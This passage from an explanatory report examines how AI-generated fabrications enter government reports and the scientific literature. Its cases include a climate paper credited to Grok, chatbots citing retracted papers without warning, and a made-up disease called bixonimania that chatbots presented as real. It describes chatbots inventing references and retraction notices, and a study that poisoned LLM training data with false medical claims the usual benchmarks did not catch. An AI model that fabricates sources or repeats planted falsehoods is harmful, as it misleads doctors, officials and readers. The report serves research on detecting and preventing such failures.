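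The problem extends beyond these two countries. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

### The climate paper credited to Grok

All three government documents could have resulted from careless drafting, but in disputes over regulation, some authors openly use AI to argue for a conclusion. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, 2025) rejects the scientific consensus that human emissions are warming the planet. Its lead author, Grok 3 beta, is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other four are people. The journal *Science of Climate Change* accepted the paper 12 days after submission. Science Feedback, which reviews scientific claims, argues that no credible journal would credit an AI author.

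Its section on author contributions undermines supporters' claim that the paper is neutral because an AI wrote it. The four human authors say that they pointed out missing papers by Hermann Harde and by Willie Soon, one of the four, and that Grok then revised its assessment. They present the result as Grok's "true belief", but it is poor independent evidence because they chose the papers that prompted the revision.

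They also report correcting "numerous inaccuracies" in Grok's references, but they missed some. In the conclusion, the reference number for one of Harde's papers leads to a study of Antarctic ice, and the number for a report by Soon leads to a set of US temperature records.

One of the paper's main arguments is that human emissions are negligible because they make up only about 4% of the carbon that enters the atmosphere each year. But carbon also leaves the atmosphere, and the change in concentration depends on the difference. By the paper's own figures, people emit 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while the oceans and land absorb about 8 billion. The remaining 2 billion tonnes would add almost one part per million to the atmosphere every year.

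It is less clear whether the paper counts as fabrication. Its AI authorship is declared, and the journal labelled it a review. But the methods section describes a study that tests climate models against temperature records, while the results mostly repeat figures from earlier papers. The contributions section lists drafting, steering and correcting, but not running an analysis. If nobody ran one, the methods section describes work that was not done.

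The paper gathered more than a million views on Musk's social network X after the anti-vaccine blogger Robert Malone promoted it, according to an AFP fact check republished by CEDMO. Experts told AFP that scientists dispute some of the works it cites (the Bangkok Post carries AFP's report as *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*). The human authors demanded a retraction and an apology from AFP, and a press release on Camp Constitution's site lists Grok among those making the demand.

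Someone also submitted the paper to Alaska's Senate in opposition to a bill that would create a commission on climate change. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists the paper among the documents for a hearing on 25 March 2025, a week after the journal accepted it. The committee advanced an amended version of the bill on 15 April, according to Open States' *SB 120* (2025). Three of the five members who signed the committee's report made no recommendation, and nothing in the bill's history indicates whether the paper influenced them.

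There is also no sign that the paper affected a much larger US decision, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The EPA's climate rules rested on that finding, and the agency argued that it had no legal authority to regulate on that basis. The administration even dropped a disputed Energy Department report from the decision, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*.

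### Is there a coordinated campaign?

Evidence hacking, the coordinated manipulation of evidence, is clearly possible, and the Grok case shows how quickly an LLM-written paper can get from a minor journal to a legislature. But no one appears to have documented a coordinated campaign.

The Grok paper resembles evidence hacking in that its human authors wanted a particular conclusion. But it is a single paper whose authors gave their names and declared their use of AI, so it is ordinary advocacy, even if its argument is bad. To prove evidence hacking, an investigator would have to connect seemingly independent papers to a common organiser, perhaps through payments, shared drafts or messages.

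The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, since a successful campaign would stay hidden. But anyone planning one would have to consider whether it was worth the effort, because HHS imposed its grant conditions with only seven footnotes on body literacy, most of them unsound, and the Grok paper reached a large audience without any pretence of independence.

### Lost time and lost trust

False references take up officials' time even when they do not change a decision. DEWR has published emails in which one of its deputy secretaries dealt with a journalist's questions about the Deloitte report, including one about a suspect reference to a book on Australia's welfare agency. The finance department also became involved, and has released a letter in which Deloitte refers to a discussion on 25 August 2025, three days after the *Australian Financial Review* published academics' concerns.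 The records show that senior people in at least two departments dealt with the errors, but not how many hours they spent.

Checking every reference in advance would also take time. At five minutes each, looking up the MAHA report's 522 footnotes would take an official about 44 hours. Reading each source for half an hour to see whether it supported the claim would take 261 hours, or more than six working weeks. An LLM can produce a false reference in seconds, far less time than an official needs to check one.

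People can also use fabrication as an excuse to dismiss sound research. The seven nonexistent sources were only 1.3% of the MAHA report's footnotes, but they gave its opponents a reason to ignore the rest of the report, including well-supported findings. Mariana Figueiro, who ran the sleep study on college students, told NOTUS that she had more relevant research the commission could have cited.

Retractions for ordinary mistakes are already used to question climate science as a whole. In 2025 researchers retracted a *Nature* paper estimating that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, after others criticised their data and methods, according to Retraction Watch. Nobody had shown that they invented anything. The American Spectator's *Two Retractions Raise the Question* discusses the case under a headline asking whether climate science is really settled. A flawed estimate of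 economic costs has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

Automated reference checkers could make such attacks easier. In Badalova and Mayr's test, RefChecker wrongly flagged about half of the good references. At that rate, it would flag more than 260 references in a report with 522 genuine footnotes. An opponent could publish the list as proof of fabrication, and the report's authors would have to answer it item by item.

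These examples show how the harm could arise, but they do not measure it. One way to measure it would be to ask people how much they trust a sound report before and after they learn that another report contains false references.

### What governments check

In all three government cases, people outside the responsible agency found the errors, and only after publication.

| Document | False references found | Who found them | Time from publication to exposure |
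|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | 7 nonexistent sources among 522 footnotes | Reporters | 1 week |
| Deloitte's review | Nonexistent papers and an invented court quotation | A university researcher | About 7 weeks |
| Teenage pregnancy grant notices | 2 apparently invented articles and 3 in the wrong journals, out of 7 | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Less than 3 months |

Each of these documents had readers with a reason to look closely. False references in a routine report that no journalist or opposing lawyer reads could go unnoticed for years, so the known cases are probably a minority.

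It is unclear whether any government now routinely checks that the references in its reports exist. DEWR could later recover some of its money under its contract, while the grant applicants had to go to court. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact that without clear disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether a report's information is based on real evidence.

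A department could put much of the burden of checking citations on whoever drafts the report by requiring a copy of every cited source with the relevant passage marked. A drafter cannot supply a copy of a paper that does not exist. An official could compare each marked passage with the claim in a minute or two, so checking all 522 MAHA footnotes would take between 9 and 17 hours. The comparison would also catch many miscitations.

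## AI systems that learn from or search a contaminated literature

An official who drafts a report with a chatbot relies on papers that the chatbot's developer has probably never checked. A fabricated trial of the sepsis drug could get into the draft in three ways. The developer may have trained the chatbot on the trial's text. The chatbot may find the trial in a search and summarise it. Or a researcher may use AI to write a review that repeats the trial's result, and the chatbot may then learn from the review or find it in a search.

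These routes need different remedies. A search company can remove a paper from its index in a day, but an LLM already trained on the paper does not change until the developer retrains it.

### Model collapse

The best-known risk of training on machine-made text is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. In the simplest case, the model is just a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits many measurements, rather than an LLM.

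Suppose researchers measure the blood pressure of *M* patients and calculate the average and the variance, which measures how spread out the values are. They throw the measurements away and have a computer draw *M* new values from a bell curve with that average and variance. Then they fit a new curve to the invented values, draw from that curve, and so on. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the variance a little. After *n* rounds, the expected variance is

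original variance × (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ.

With 100 patients, an average of 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, measured over many repetitions. A few unusually wide curves raise that average, and a typical run ends with about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. With 1,000 patients, about 90% remains after 100 rounds.

Rare values disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level and the average stays the same, values more than two of the original standard deviations from the average drop from about 4.6% of the data to 0.1%. In medical text, the equivalent would be losing mentions of rare diseases and unusual side effects.

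The usual reply is that no developer has to throw the real data away. Suppose the researchers keep everything and add 100 invented values in each round. The effect is easiest to see for the average, with the spread (the variance σ²) held fixed. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a random error with variance σ²/*M*, and after *n* rounds these add up to *n*σ²/*M*. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/*i* of the pool in round *i*, so its error counts for much less. The total is then

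(σ²/*M*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/*M*. With batches of 100, the average is typically wrong by a full standard deviation after 100 rounds of replacement, but by only 0.13 standard deviations if the data accumulate. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression. The error grows without limit when new data replace old, and its expected value stays bounded when they accumulate.

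A bounded error can still do harm. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes research arguing that accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whether collapse means an error that grows without limit or a model that does worse than it would have done on real data alone. If 1% of a huge set of blood pressure readings comes from a model whose average is 10 points too high, the pooled average will be 0.1 points too high, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't change that.

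Recent work tries to establish how much real data is enough, and the answers vary with the kind of model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. For diffusion models, which many image generators use, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that errors kept building up with 10% fresh data in each round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) lists three factors that matter: the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept, and how the size of the training set changes.

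These results are hard to apply to the scientific literature, because machine-written text is not the same as synthetic data. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Future models could therefore learn from more uniform prose. But if the sepsis team treats 200 patients and has an LLM tidy the English, its paper still adds data from 200 real patients to the record. As long as most papers report real measurements, collapse is probably a less urgent danger for policy than an LLM that has learned a particular false claim.

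### Learning a specific falsehood

An LLM can learn a specific falsehood in one round of training, whereas model collapse takes repeated rounds and gradually removes rare content, whether true or false. An LLM that has kept all its variety can therefore still have learned that a useless drug prevents deaths from sepsis. Adding real data is the best protection against collapse, but it does little to correct this error if none of the added papers concerns that drug.

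In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, researchers replaced far less than 1% of a large training dataset with machine-written articles containing false medical claims, then trained LLMs on the result. These LLMs produced more harmful medical statements than ones trained on the original text, but did about as well on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

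The researchers proposed a filter that checks the medical claims in an LLM's answer against a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This should work well for settled questions, but it is less useful for new findings because the database will not yet contain them, whether they are true or false. Guideline panels are mostly interested in new findings when they update their advice.

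The *Nature Medicine* researchers planted their falsehoods, but LLMs also pick up accidental errors. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small structures. "Vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software that digitised them had read across the gap between two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through an unrelated accident, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

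Snoswell and colleagues tested whether LLMs had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the 1950s articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages that many developers train on.

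Journals had meanwhile published the phrase without noticing. A Russian chemist spotted it in 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The paper matched an authorship advertisement on Telegram, and Springer Nature retracted it in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

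The completions are good evidence that LLMs had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence that LLMs put it into the papers. The prompts came from the articles where the error began, so the completions don't show how often a chatbot would use the phrase when describing an experiment. The first two Iranian papers predate GPT-3, and the wastewater paper predates ChatGPT. Translation and copying could therefore explain many of the 22 papers.

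The phrase was easy to trace because it is absurd and appears almost nowhere else. A false claim in ordinary medical language, such as a 45% fall in sepsis deaths, could not be traced this way.

### Retracted papers in chatbots' answers

An LLM may fail to identify a paper as retracted even when its training data extends well past the retraction. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three LLMs without internet access on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the LLMs' training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the LLMs wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. In nearly 49,000 answers about sound papers, they wrongly answered that the paper had been retracted only 28 times.

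The LLMs had learned about some of the retractions. All three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when fewer than one would be expected if their answers were unrelated. But their explanations were often wrong, and some included an invented retraction notice. Since Thelwall chose famous cases, LLMs have probably learned even less about the retraction of an obscure drug trial.

A chatbot that can search the web could check whether a paper has been retracted, but it may not do so. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in 46 of those answers. Grok 3 used a retracted paper 69 times and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its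 answers, so the low count doesn't show that it screened out retracted work. Each question quoted a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so the questions were almost bound to bring up the retracted papers. Ordinary questions would do so less often.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, used more natural questions. They tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

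| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in the topic overview or article list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The zeros for the last three tools are surprising because these tools are made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases and do not update them often enough from sources such as PubMed. The zeros also exaggerate the difference, because a tool failed on a paper if even one of its five answers was wrong, and the researchers counted "controversial" as wrong if the tool did not mention the retraction. The last column is closer to what a reader would encounter, and there the research tools did about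 as badly as Claude and Perplexity, or slightly worse. However, a tool could also score well on that measure by failing to find the paper.

Repeating a question sometimes changed the result. For Consensus, 19 of 75 repeated answers got a different mark the second time, so a reader could not rely on the absence of a warning in a single answer.

For *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, the librarian who traced the nonexistent education paper, tested many tools with a single retracted paper. RAG systems search for documents and then have an LLM answer from them. Tay took the retracted paper, a well-publicised 2020 paper on mentoring, and turned its title into a question. The "deep research" agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity flagged the retraction, as did two academic tools. Several others, including SciSpace and Undermind,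 summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. The agents may have done well because the case was famous and a web search would find news about it.

Chatbots do not reliably identify retracted papers in a reference list. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions, 50 of his other papers, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly marked almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other J. Boldts' papers. The chatbots seem to have judged partly by the author's reputation instead of looking up each paper.

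These rates are for 2025 products and may not apply to current ones, because developers have replaced most of the models tested.

### A disease that does not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues made up a disease called bixonimania. They described it as sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens, and published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

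The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one of the papers stated that it was made up. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had expected someone or something to filter the preprints out.

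By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, as *Nature* reported and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They mentioned bixonimania only after she ruled those out and, when asked about screens, said she spent a lot of time in front of one.

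Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how training data shape an LLM, but the early answers appeared within weeks, which suggests that they came from search, since developers take months to train and release a model. A search for an invented word returns only the pages its inventor wrote, so the chatbots found nothing that contradicted those pages. A search for a new drug with one published trial would likewise find nothing to contradict that trial.

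The medical wording may have mattered more than the jokes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 LLMs with 3.4 million prompts. The models' safeguards could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when both used familiar clinical language.

Human authors also treated the invented disease as real. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in November 2024, reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at an Indian hospital. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites one of the preprints. The journal retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor,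 Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the journal's staff no longer trusted the accuracy or origin of the work because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision.

The server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the second of the preprints, on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. That year, ChatGPT told *Nature* that the condition was probably made up and, a few days later, that it was real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information.

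The experiment put a false disease into medical advice and into a journal. Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted doctors and patients about how to limit the harm. The experiment also shows how little an evidence hacker would need, at least on a subject nobody else has written about.

### How errors could return to the literature

An AI-written review could carry an error back into the material that AI systems use. Suppose five authors each use a research agent that finds the fabricated sepsis trial and summarises it, and each publishes the summary in a review. A search for the drug will then return the trial and five reviews, all favouring it. An LLM answering from those documents may present one invented trial as broad agreement. If the journal then retracts the trial, the five reviews will remain in the literature.

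Researchers have measured several steps of this process separately. Some systematic reviews pool paper-mill studies, chatbots use retracted papers without warning users, and most invented references in preprints survive into the published versions. LLMs also tend to exaggerate. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study in which LLM summaries overgeneralised research findings in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and were nearly five times as likely to do so as human summaries. An AI-written review could therefore overstate a paper's claims even if the paper itself was reliable.

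There is also some evidence that AI narrows what authors cite. Zhao and colleagues found that, in papers containing invented references, the genuine references favoured already productive and widely cited researchers more than the references in similar papers did. If LLMs suggested many of these genuine references, less prominent work would become harder to find with each round of reviews, much as rare values disappear in model collapse. But such papers have inexperienced authors, who might also cite famous names without a chatbot's help.

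Nobody appears to have measured the whole loop, in which an AI system learns an error from the literature, an author publishes that system's output, and the publication makes a later system more likely to repeat the error. The bixonimania case comes closest. Osmanovic Thunström thinks chatbots treated the disease as more credible once a peer-reviewed paper mentioned it. This is plausible, but she has not reported comparing their answers before and after. It is also unclear whether the Indian authors learned of the disease from a chatbot or found the preprint themselves.

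Chauhan tries to estimate how much a loop of this kind could distort science. Chauhan starts with the "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. In psychology, if papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan then assumes that an automated research system multiplies the distortion by 1.4 when it retrieves papers, by 1.3 when it writes about them and by 1.2 when it evaluates the result, or by 2.18 in all.

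The three multipliers are rough guesses based on studies of other things, as Chauhan acknowledges. Their product also can't be a literal increase in the gap, because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.56 could grow at most 1.8 times. Chauhan therefore treats the result as an index and argues that smaller multipliers would still compound. That is true if all three stages favour positive results, but nobody has yet measured them in one working system.

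### Retraction data, filters and source weighting

The simplest remedy for search tools is to have ordinary software look up the DOI of each cited paper in a retraction database before an answer is displayed, and add a warning if there is a match. This does not rely on the LLM's judgement. Tests by *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by the research blog beSpacific, found that several AI search tools cited retracted papers, and one of them, Consensus, did better after adding retraction data.

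Labelling a retracted paper is often better than deleting it. A doctor who has already read the sepsis trial needs to know that the journal retracted it, and won't find out from a tool that has deleted the trial. LLMs seem to identify retractions when the text they are given includes a warning. Thelwall's collection of supposedly sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the three LLMs identified the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but the contrast with the 161 unlabelled papers is large.

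Retraction data cover only what journals have retracted. They would not have identified the bixonimania preprints for almost two years, and would miss more than 70% of suspected paper-mill papers.

Developers can also filter retracted papers out of training data, but the delay before retraction is a bigger problem there. If retraction takes about 34 months on average, a fabricated paper may enter the training data of several successive models before it is retracted. Developers can filter by phrase instead, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove their own article, from which an LLM could learn that the phrase is a mistake.

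Source weighting makes a system rely less on sources that seem unreliable, and is meant to deal with bad papers that nobody has retracted. Giving preprints little weight would have limited bixonimania's influence until a journal mentioned it. Citation counts are a poor guide because paper mills sell citations. Citing retracted work is a warning sign, but too weak to justify excluding a paper. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data, a developer who excluded every paper that cited retracted work would have discarded 218,561 papers to avoid 683 later retractions.

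An LLM could in principle assess each paper itself. Thelwall tested this too, asking the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. One model reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal. The lowest rate from any model was 58%, for a humanities journal. A few of the reported errors Thelwall checked were real but minor, and others were not errors at all. Weighting papers by these judgements would penalise nearly every paper.

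The weight given to a study could instead depend on evidence that it took place, such as a matching trial registration or data that others have checked. This would favour trials for their documentation rather than their writing, but it would also count against honest older studies that were never registered.

Chauhan proposes that developers test how well their systems handle retracted work, include databases of negative results, and disclose what they trained on. Disclosure would make errors easier to trace, though it would not remove them. Snoswell and colleagues had to infer from a model's completions that it had learned a scanning error. With a list of training sources, a journal that retracts a drug trial could identify the models trained on it and tell their developers.
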